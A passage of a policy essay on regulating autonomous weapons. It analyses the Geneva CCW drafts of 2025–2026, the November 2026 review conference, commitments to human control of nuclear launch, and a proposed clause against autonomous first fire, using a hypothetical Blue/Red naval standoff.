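The limit on the number of attacks would matter more in a fast exchange. In the earlier exchange of doubling salvoes, both fleets emptied their launchers within fourteen seconds. Suppose each fleet's software could fire only three missiles without a person's approval. Blue would fire one, Red two, Blue its remaining two and Red its last one. The exchange would stop after six missiles and about six seconds, and both supervisors would then have to decide whether to continue. This stop would resemble the five-second pause that steadied the market in 2010. But the draft sets no figure for the limit,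 so Blue could comply by choosing fifty.

Under another measure, states should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" give it a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A working off switch might save a second helicopter after the first was lost. But the "and/or" weakens the measure, because Blue could comply by fitting a timer without being able to recall its boats.

The last measure in the list is to keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects, which include Red's helicopter.

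The part on preparation addresses the problem that the CFE Treaty missed. It says states should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. If Blue's technicians installed such an update, Blue's lawyers would check whether the new software can comply with humanitarian law and report to Blue. States should also test their weapons in realistic simulations and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Training against that bias could have helped the crew of the Patriot that shot down the Tornado. Better tests might have included a helicopter flying low at dusk, but Blue's tests still could not include Red's software.

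The draft's accountability measures include understandable displays, clear instructions and trained personnel, partly to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements". That goal is also relevant to crisis stability. The duty to investigate is narrower. States must have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Shooting down a military helicopter by mistake may not be such a violation, and if Blue investigated anyway, it could keep the findings secret.

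The draft does not require states to notify others of a deployment, mark a weapon or signal what it is doing, share data about an accident, or let anyone verify compliance. It also has no rule for a crisis short of war. The only information it invites states to exchange is about legal reviews. This exchange is voluntary, and states may withhold whatever they consider a matter of national security or commercial secrecy.

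If every state followed the December draft, there would probably be fewer mistaken attacks. But after one happened, Red's admirals would still have to work out from the outside whether Blue had meant it.

### What changed by September

The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, keeps the general structure of the December draft. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result" when presenting it to a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table compares the main clauses with what the chair and the delegations said about the later text.

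| December 2025 draft | Possible effect in the strait | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers any weapon that identifies, selects and engages a target by itself | Includes Blue's boats whatever they attack | Adds "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| No making, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that no one could use lawfully | Very little, since Blue can use its boats lawfully | The chair removed it the day before adoption |
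| Human judgement and control, to comply with international law | Might bring in the law on starting a war | "Control and human judgment", to comply with the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Fewer accidents and shorter exchanges of fire | The number of attacks was missing from the text debated in the final week |
| The weapon may not significantly change its own mission | Blue can predict its boats better | Survived |
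| Legal reviews | Blue's lawyers examine the software | Survived |

The second row shows the deleted paragraph that Austria, Brazil and Belgium specifically regretted losing. In the 3 September transcript (United Nations, 2026), In den Bosch explains that he took it out and left it for future negotiations because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. The paragraph was the closest the draft came to traditional arms control, since it applied to owning and selling weapons as well as using them. Armenia regretted that the text did not address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons. Neither the paragraph nor rules on transfer and diversion would have restrained Blue much. The paragraph banned only weapons that no one could use lawfully, so it would not have covered a weapon like Blue's, which is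 frightening even when used lawfully.

The third row matters more for escalation than it seems to, and the delegates argued over it at length. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Its delegate pointed out, in another transcript from the United Nations (2026), that other rules might apply too, including the law governing the use of force. That law determines whether Blue may attack Red at all. Israel objected that the wording would import obligations from other legal regimes into a paragraph about armed conflict. The United States proposed a reference to the law applicable in armed conflict, and Britain and Canada supported it. In den Bosch later described the adopted requirement in nearly those words. Bangladesh's phrase contained no rule about crises, but it was the place in the operative text where such a rule could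 most easily have been added.

States also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had complained that the old order made it easy to read the phrase as continuous human control of the weapon. Under the new wording, a person need not exercise the control at the time of the attack, so limits that an engineer wrote into the software months earlier might count. Britain argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls needed. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

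One proposed edit, apparently from Ireland, would instead have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon was operating. A supervisor could then call off an attack when circumstances changed, which is roughly what a government in a crisis would want. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and no person could intervene meaningfully. Singapore is right about the missiles, but two automated fleets could, in the same few seconds, get into a fight that neither government wanted.

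Even the Red Cross delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Like Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, the delegate asked the group to restore the limit on the number of attacks. The delegate also asked it to restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as warships, because a building that soldiers use today may be civilian tomorrow. That restriction makes sense in a city but is irrelevant to the strait.

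### The last day

By the afternoon of Thursday 3 September, most delegations thought they were nearly finished. South Korea's delegate said the group had already arrived. Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that any further deletion could put the whole package at risk. Russia described it as a step in the right direction that needed more fine-tuning. The American delegate praised the overall approach and said the remaining work was a "technical exercise" of stating legal principles accurately and making clear where the text went beyond the law.

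On Friday, Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about whether the talks would produce any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair suspended the formal meeting, stopped the clock so that the session would not officially end, and called the delegates back for 7:30 that evening.

The fullest account of the closed talks comes from the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. According to Prokerala's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text after officials switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries brought. The two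 delegations removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethics, and a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Neither government responded to the Post's questions.

The December draft contained the clause on ethics but not the words "predictable" and "reliable", which were added during 2026. The American argument on Thursday may explain their removal, and it is legally reasonable. Humanitarian law has no general rule that weapons must be predictable, and a somewhat erratic weapon may be lawful in an empty stretch of sea. But predictability is close to the most important thing Red could want from Blue's boats. Lawyers who edited the text to match humanitarian law would therefore have had good legal grounds for deleting the requirement that did most to prevent escalation.

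Pentagon directive 3000.09 contains several similar provisions, including human checks on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive is under revision, according to the Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and the government had not published one by late September. If the new directive drops those provisions too, the United States will have neither an international commitment nor a national rule on these points.

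Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, was less pessimistic than the press coverage. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### If nobody would die

The new words in paragraph 25 make it unclear whether the text covers a machine built to attack other uncrewed machines. The December draft covered any weapon that could find and attack a target without an operator's intervention, including one that someone could use merely to damage objects. A later version from the chair, which Sari (2026) quotes, did not mention death either. The adopted version covers a weapon capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

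Paragraph 25 probably covers most weapons built only to attack uncrewed machines. The chair's test of what a system is capable of doing also applies to the manner of attack, according to the United Nations transcript, and the group did not adopt proposals to judge weapons by their design purpose. So if Blue builds a missile boat solely to sink Red's uncrewed boats, the paragraph still covers it, because the same missile could kill the crew of a frigate.

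A weapon that could hardly kill anyone, such as a small interceptor that throws a net over other drones, seems to fall outside the paragraph.

A harder case is a missile boat whose software recognises only uncrewed hulls. Its missile can kill, but the boat would select a crewed ship only by mistake. Blue could argue that the whole system, including its software, is incapable of a lethal attack. Red could answer that software makes mistakes, as it did with the helicopter, and the chair's reading seems to favour Red. If Blue's argument held, the boat would become a lethal autonomous weapon whenever someone loaded a longer list of targets. The paragraph does not settle the matter, and under one of its subparagraphs it is without prejudice to future understandings.

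Humanitarian lawyers can accept that the talks leave out weapons that cannot kill, since the CCW does not exist to address them. The omission is a bigger problem for escalation. Suppose Blue used a hundred net-throwing interceptors to bring down every drone Red uses to watch the strait. Nobody would die, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that Red would not be very angry about the drones. But Red's admirals would have lost sight of Blue's fleet, and they might reasonably think that an attack was coming.

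EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the paragraph may cover too much. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text refers only to components "operating together". In a network where any radar can pass a target to any launcher, it is unclear which parts belong to the autonomous weapon, and the answer may change from minute to minute. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. The article questions this and points out that states might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

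The chair also explained that a human choice of target keeps a weapon outside the definition only if people picked a specific group, such as a particular formation, and not just a category such as missile boats. That explanation does not settle the earlier case of the tanks that scatter before the drones reach them.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference, where the parties would decide what to do with the report, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, slightly over half of the treaty's members. During the conference the coalition raised its count to 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a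 legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The main advocates of a binding protocol were Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Belgium and Austria. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. It also mentioned the effect of autonomous weapons on peace and security, but the protocol it wanted was a humanitarian one that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

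Russia still saw no need to add to existing law. Its delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that human control was important but each state should decide its form. The United States favoured voluntary norms over prohibitions, Jurist reports. China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate reached by consensus. It isn't opposed to rules as such, since it has long distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. One feature of the unacceptable kind is that nobody can stop them once they are running.

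The CCW decides by consensus, so any of these governments could block a decision even if the other 127 parties supported it. The rule also applies to procedure. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which threw the conference into disarray before delegates had discussed any weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining over the next four days. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but he reports the sequence of drafts in detail. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the main proposal, which was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

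By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon the text on the screen included the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol. The next version replaced "provisions" with "elements" and dropped the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol.

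By about two in the morning, the supporters had reduced their proposal to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

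The supporters gave way each time because the talks would otherwise have ended without an agreement. Russia could accept that outcome, since it thought existing law was enough. Under consensus, a state that is content with failure has a great advantage over one that needs a result, even if a hundred other states support the second. The United States benefited from the same rule, but because Russia held out longest, it is hard to tell how far the United States would have gone by itself.

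The Group of Governmental Experts will therefore meet again in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards, again by consensus, whether it is binding. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

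The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In August it had argued that the group's draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for such rules (ICRC). After the conference it repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The outcome that night probably set back efforts to address escalation less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Even while supporters still hoped for a protocol, its stated purpose was mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate. A strong protocol on those lines would have protected people in wartime, and would have reduced accidents if it restored the limit on the number of attacks. It still would not have given Red's admirals a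 contact on the other side.

The talks have not decided whether their outcome will be legally binding, which may make it slightly easier to address escalation. Russia and the United States object to new prohibitions, but both have accepted rules with each other on signals and dangerous manoeuvres since 1972. A voluntary annex on notifying deployments or reporting accidents would therefore be more familiar to them than a ban. The new mandate does not seem to forbid such an annex, but someone would have to propose it, and every party would have to agree that it belonged in a humanitarian convention.

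### Where the United Nations does mention war

Outside the CCW, officials and governments have more readily linked autonomous weapons to the outbreak of war. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for binding rules. They said a "race toward greater autonomy" was already well under way (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*) and warned against designing weapons that "make it easier to wage war" (ICRC). Their warning was about a lower threshold for using force, but in practice they asked for a protocol to a humanitarian convention.

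The General Assembly has gone further in its resolutions. It decides by majority vote, and its remit includes peace and security in general. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, it expressed concern about their effects on global security and on regional and international stability. It named the risks of an arms race and of a lower threshold for conflict, two of the main dangers in the strait. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

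The Assembly stated these concerns in the preamble, as reasons for the resolution. In the operative paragraphs, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A second resolution, in 2024, set up consultations in New York that were open to every UN member and could cover security and ethics as well as humanitarian law. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and neither of these proposed a notification rule, a hotline or a limit on what two fleets may do when they meet.

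In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against this one, as did Russia.

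## Binding limits designed to prevent escalation

Outside the General Assembly, American and Chinese presidents have agreed twice since 2024 that people should make certain military decisions. Neither understanding is a treaty, but both concern how a war might start or spread.

### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further by calling for human control over all the systems that command nuclear weapons, including the communications and software that inform a decision. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not start a nuclear attack by itself.

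The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first, that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems, and that China's reasoning was similar to theirs. The votes are weak evidence that any of these states wants a machine to launch its missiles.

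Even a president who alone can order a launch may depend on software to determine whether enemy missiles are coming, just as the Patriot crew depended on their computer. RSIS notes that such software has little real data to learn from, so it could do well in simulations and then fail in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might bar officers from reporting an attack as confirmed until two independent kinds of sensor have detected it.

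After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Blue could keep this promise, which seems to cover conventional war as well, and still lose control of its boats. Shooting down one helicopter is not a major operation, and Blue's admirals were "involved" when they approved the patrol.

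An American and a Chinese expert had made more specific suggestions in September, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, they suggested putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control of consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. In the scenario, Red's admirals could use that hotline the evening they lose their helicopter.

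According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be more achievable than agreements on other nuclear or AI questions. That is a low standard, at least on the nuclear side. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

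A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is probably easier to obtain, because few leaders want to hand over that decision. It is also nearly impossible to verify because, as CNAS points out, an adversary could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. And it applies only to the last step of escalation. If software starts a battle in the strait and the fighting spreads, a human will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but only after the conflict has become much worse than either government wanted.

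### Where, when and how often a weapon may fire

Other rules would apply earlier. For example, Blue and Red could agree that no weapon may choose its own targets within 100 kilometres of a nuclear missile base or an early-warning radar. Red could then more easily tell an ordinary patrol from an attempt to disarm it. In Laird's Baltic scenario, though, NATO is already fighting and has strong military reasons to attack radars that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a rule that both sides had kept for years in peacetime might break down within a week.

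Submarines are harder to protect with a zone, because Red can't mark a zone around its missile submarines without revealing roughly where they are. Red could name a square of sea 200 kilometres on each side and keep them somewhere inside. Blue's autonomous weapons would then have to stay out of 40,000 square kilometres of water, some of which Blue may claim.

A binding limit on duration, area or number of attacks would need specific figures, like the one hour in the 1907 mine rule. The Geneva drafts left these out. If a boat's permission to fire expired after six hours unless a person renewed it, and a crisis began at a random moment, the permission granted before the crisis would have three hours left on average. This would be an improvement on permission that lasts for a week-long patrol, but it would not prevent an accident in the first minute.

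A limit of one attack per human approval would do more. In the earlier exchange of doubling salvoes, Blue would fire one missile, Red would fire one back, and both boats would then have to wait for their supervisors to approve another attack. But this works only if the limit applies to the whole fleet. If it applies to each boat, the haze that misleads all fifty of Blue's boats at once would still lead to fifty wrongful attacks. Blue could instead give permission to one boat at a time, but this would leave the other forty-nine less able to defend themselves.

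The parties would also have to decide what a boat does when it loses contact with shore. The Pentagon's 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that had lost contact from attacking targets no operator had selected. A treaty could extend this rule to all armed uncrewed boats and require them to return to base. Red could then jam Blue's patrol to keep it from attacking new targets and force it to withdraw, so the parties would need to restrict jamming too, as the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities does.

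Caps on numbers could reduce the advantage of firing first, but that depends on what states cap. When each side had fifty boats with one accurate missile apiece, the side that fired first ended with 42 boats and the other with 10. If a treaty cut both fleets to ten boats, the result would be about eight to two, so firing first would be just as decisive.

Suppose each side keeps 50 boats but only 20 missiles, and nobody can tell from outside which boats carry them. Blue fires all 20 and sinks 16 boats. Red still has 34 boats and about 14 missiles, which it uses to sink 11 of Blue's boats. Blue ends with 39 boats to Red's 34 and no missiles, so it gains little by starting a war. Cold War negotiators reasoned similarly about missiles with several warheads, each of which could destroy an enemy missile. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it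 never came into force.

A cap on "swarms" would be harder to define, because whether fifty boats are one swarm or fifty patrols depends on their software. Red can at least count boats by radar. If only ten may be in the strait and the rest must stay 60 nautical miles away, a boat travelling at 30 knots would take two hours to arrive, which gives Red time to ask what is going on. This works only if the boats' missiles have a range much shorter than 60 nautical miles.

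| Rule | Accidents | Fast interaction | Misread intentions | Advantage of shooting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | No effect below the nuclear level | Prevents an automatic nuclear exchange | Little effect | Little effect |
| No autonomous fire near nuclear forces | Fewer where they are most dangerous | Less of it in those areas | Patrols look less like a disarming attack | Nuclear forces feel safer |
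| Permission expires after six hours | Somewhat fewer | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| One attack per approval, across the fleet | Stops a repeat | Strong effect | One shot looks less like an offensive | Weak, because software can remove the limit |
| Hold fire when the link fails | Fewer during jamming | Strong effect during jamming | Some help | May grow, because jamming disarms a fleet |
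| Fewer missiles than boats | No effect | Shorter exchanges | Little effect | Strong effect |

### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, keep them away from civilians, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

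Campaigners want much the same. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries support a binding instrument and criticises the Geneva talks for not dealing with weapons that target people.

How far a ban on unpredictable weapons would prevent escalation depends on what states count as a weapon's effect. Blue can predict quite well how its boat will behave on a test range, but not what will happen when the boat encounters Red's secret software. If states counted the other side's automated reaction as an effect, the ban might cover almost any autonomous weapon that two rivals sent into the same water. Negotiators would more likely ask whether the weapon hits what its users expect, and most of Blue's boats would pass that test.

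A ban on targeting people would stop machines from identifying and attacking soldiers by their body heat, but it would barely change the risk of escalation in the strait. Blue's boat targets missiles and aircraft, so the ban would not stop it from firing on the helicopter, even though the helicopter has a crew. The rule about civilians could slightly increase the risk, because a navy that can't use its autonomous weapons near a harbour has more reason to send them to open water, where it meets the other navy.

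Requiring a supervisor with a working off switch would help more, but if states wrote this as a rule on the conduct of hostilities, it might not apply in the strait before fighting begins. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* has the same limitation, because it proposes regulating the weapons' use, as the CCW's amended mines protocol does for mines, instead of banning them in advance.

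### A clause about firing first

Arkin, Kaelbling, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, came nearer to the problem. The group included both supporters and opponents of a ban, and among its measures against unintended escalation was a policy that autonomous weapons should not start hostilities without explicit human authorisation. Here is how Blue and Red might write that down:

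> Outside a declared conflict between the parties, an armed uncrewed vessel or aircraft may not fire at the other party's forces unless an identified officer has ordered that attack. Without an order, it may fire only at a munition approaching it at more than 200 metres a second, and not at whatever launched the munition. If it loses contact with its supervisor, it must leave the area, and the same limits on firing apply as it leaves.

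The clause covers any craft that carries a weapon and has nobody on board, without defining AI or autonomy. An inspector can see whether a craft meets both conditions. Blue could avoid the clause by putting one sailor on each of its fifty boats, but that would put those sailors at risk.

"Ordered that attack" needs a narrow definition, or Blue's admirals could sign an order every morning to attack whatever comes close. The order should name one target or one specific group that the boat has already detected, and it should expire within a few minutes. "Declared conflict" also needs a definition, since states rarely declare war now. It could mean that one party has told the other over the hotline that it is suspending the clause. A government planning a surprise attack would not give notice, but a frightened government might, and its notice would at least let the other side know the extent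 of its fear.

The exception for fast munitions exists because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in 17 seconds, which is too short for a supervisor who needs 30. A slow attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover the same distance, which is long enough. No helicopter can fly at 200 metres a second, so the exception would not have covered Red's helicopter. A fast jet could still fit the exception, so aircraft like the Tornado might remain at risk.

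The clause would apply to navies, coast guards and contractors in the strait and for some distance around it. It would not limit what Blue does in its own harbours.

Evidence of a breach would be fairly good. Red's radar and cameras can record which side fired and at what. They can't show whether an officer gave the order, so Blue would have to give an agreed intermediary the sealed record of the engagement within, say, 12 hours. If Blue had no valid record, the attack would count as a breach. A record of a genuine order would clear Blue of breaking this clause, but it would also prove that Blue had attacked Red on purpose, which the UN Charter forbids unless Blue was defending itself.

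Blue would therefore have every reason to claim a malfunction, and the clause makes that claim harder to believe. Suppose half of all first shots would be mistakes without the clause, and the clause prevents nine in ten of those mistakes but no deliberate attacks. Only one in eleven of the remaining first shots, or about 9 percent, would then be a mistake. In the earlier calculation, a concession such as withdrawing all fifty boats raised Red's estimate of the probability that the shot was a mistake from 50 to 83 percent. With the clause, the same concession would raise it from 9 to only 33 percent.

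The clause is still worth having. Even if Red went from misjudging two mistakes in ten to misjudging six in ten, it would misjudge 70 percent fewer overall, because there would be a tenth as many mistakes. But the required response to a malfunction would have to be more burdensome for a dishonest government than a simple withdrawal. Blue might have to call within an hour, keep every boat with the same software in port until Red had watched a trial of the repair, and pay compensation without arguing about fault. In return, Red would promise not to retaliate for 24 hours unless Blue attacked again.

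The parties would keep the figures in an annex and review them every year, as the American and Soviet navies reviewed their incidents. CNAS finds that rules on new weapons have a better chance when they focus on a weapon's intended purpose than when they depend on technical details. A rule such as "no attack without an order" could still apply to a weapon with a new sensor or a different kind of software, but a limit of 200 metres a second could be outdated within five years. The annual meeting should also review the officers' approvals, because an officer who approved all 200 requests, each within two seconds, was effectively leaving the decision to the software.

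### The case against

Militaries have good reasons to resist such limits. The Hoover Institution notes that people are too slow to defend a ship against several fast missiles at once, so a government that agrees to slower defences may lose sailors whom a machine would have saved. If both sides keep jamming each other, as they do in Ukraine, a weapon may also need to be autonomous to work. Self-guiding weapons are not new either. CNAS (2021) describes the Bat, a radar-guided bomb that the US Navy used in 1945. It homed in on ships by itself.

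Cheating is another problem. If Red secretly lets its boats fire without human approval while Blue's wait for an officer, Blue could lose forty boats before the officer finishes reading the screen. No penalty at next year's meeting would make up for that loss. Blue can't inspect Red's software well enough to rule out cheating, so a careful Blue admiral might well refuse to sign.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. CNAS compares a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The code that steers a missile boat around a fishing fleet may have been developed for a ferry, and no treaty will make governments give it up. The New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* adds that campaigners' talk of "killer robots" appeals to emotion and cuts the argument short. That criticism is fair, since the phrase doesn't help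 us judge whether a sailor would have recognised the helicopter.

The objection about speed is right about missiles, and people who answer it usually concede this. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* suggests that a ban could exempt defences that protect human life by exclusively targeting incoming munitions. To protect Red's helicopter, the exemption would need a physical test such as the 200-metre rule. Even with that test, it would allow defences to shoot down a missile but not to fire back at the ship that launched it.

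Blue gives something up when shooting back, though distance can reduce the disadvantage. With the same missile speed and reaction time, an officer has time to order return fire before the missiles land if the boats stay at least nine kilometres apart. One order could cover the whole group of boats that had just fired. The officer would have no time to reconsider at nine kilometres, but would have about a minute at 18 kilometres, as the Patriot crew did, which is better but still short.

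The clause is meant for two governments that do not want to fight, and it gives them little reason to cheat in ordinary times. It allows Red to have an automatic mode but forbids using it outside a declared conflict. Using it secretly would help Red mainly if Red had already decided to attack, and then an officer could simply order the attack. The clause would not protect Blue from a deliberate attack, so a limit on missiles would have to address that risk.

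The general-purpose objection is the weakest of these against a rule about behaviour. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to limit particular uses of chemistry and engines. CNAS argues that the limits that failed did so because of how the weapons worked in war, not because weapons such as submarines could not be defined. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise wants to ban the weapons but not all military AI, and mentions better detection of surprise attacks as a potentially beneficial use. Such detection, if it worked, would make Red less afraid of waiting.

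### Who would have to join

After the November 2026 conference in Geneva produced a mandate that did not promise binding rules, Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. States have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted that ban in 2008.

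Binding limits would have wide support. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the General Assembly vote in autumn 2026, and the Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots also describes a little-used route inside the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to every country. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt any protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could block it.

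A first-fire agreement needs different members. Blue and Red would both have to join, and so would any ally whose armed boats patrol the strait, because Red can't always tell at night whose boat fired. That might mean China, the United States, Japan and the Philippines in the western Pacific, or Russia and its NATO neighbours in the Baltic. Taiwan would be a serious problem, since it has its own navy and Beijing does not treat it as a state that can sign treaties.

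In their 2022 CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth judge the prospects of an arms control agreement by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible or destabilising states find a weapon, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it and verify that others do, and how many states need to take part. The table applies these conditions to a treaty of willing states along the lines of the Red Cross proposal, and to the first-fire agreement.

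| Condition | Treaty among willing states | First-fire agreement among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low for most members, high for a country under attack | Low on patrol, higher in a crisis |
| Horror or danger | Machines hunting people cause strong public revulsion | Few people campaign about it, but governments fear an unwanted war |
| Clarity | Good for "no targeting people", poor for "unpredictable" | Good for who fired, weaker for "declared conflict" |
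| Ability to comply | Easy for states without the weapons | Good while links work |
| Seeing compliance | Poor, because the software is hidden | Good for the shot, weaker for the order |
| States needed | Every major producer, several of which would stay out | Two, or a few in one region |

Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans last better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, which favours the willing states. Partial limits on submarines and bombing collapsed in wartime, when states widened their targets. But the first-fire clause applies only before a war, and they note that complicated rules have worked better in peacetime and between two parties, as in the Soviet-American missile treaties. Legal status made little difference to success in their cases. Fear of how the other side would respond mattered more, and Blue and Red have that fear of each other whether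 or not their parliaments ratify an agreement.

An agreement between rivals therefore looks better for preventing escalation, though it would not protect villagers from drones that hunt people. A treaty among willing states might eventually protect them, even from those outside it. The mine ban, for example, seems to have influenced the US Army's design of the Spider munition, even though the United States never joined. Such influence takes years and works best on weapons that armies can do without. A navy that expects to lose forty boats to a first strike may not think it can do without its automatic mode.

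Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could start to make their understanding useful at sea by stating whether one boat firing at one helicopter counts as "major".
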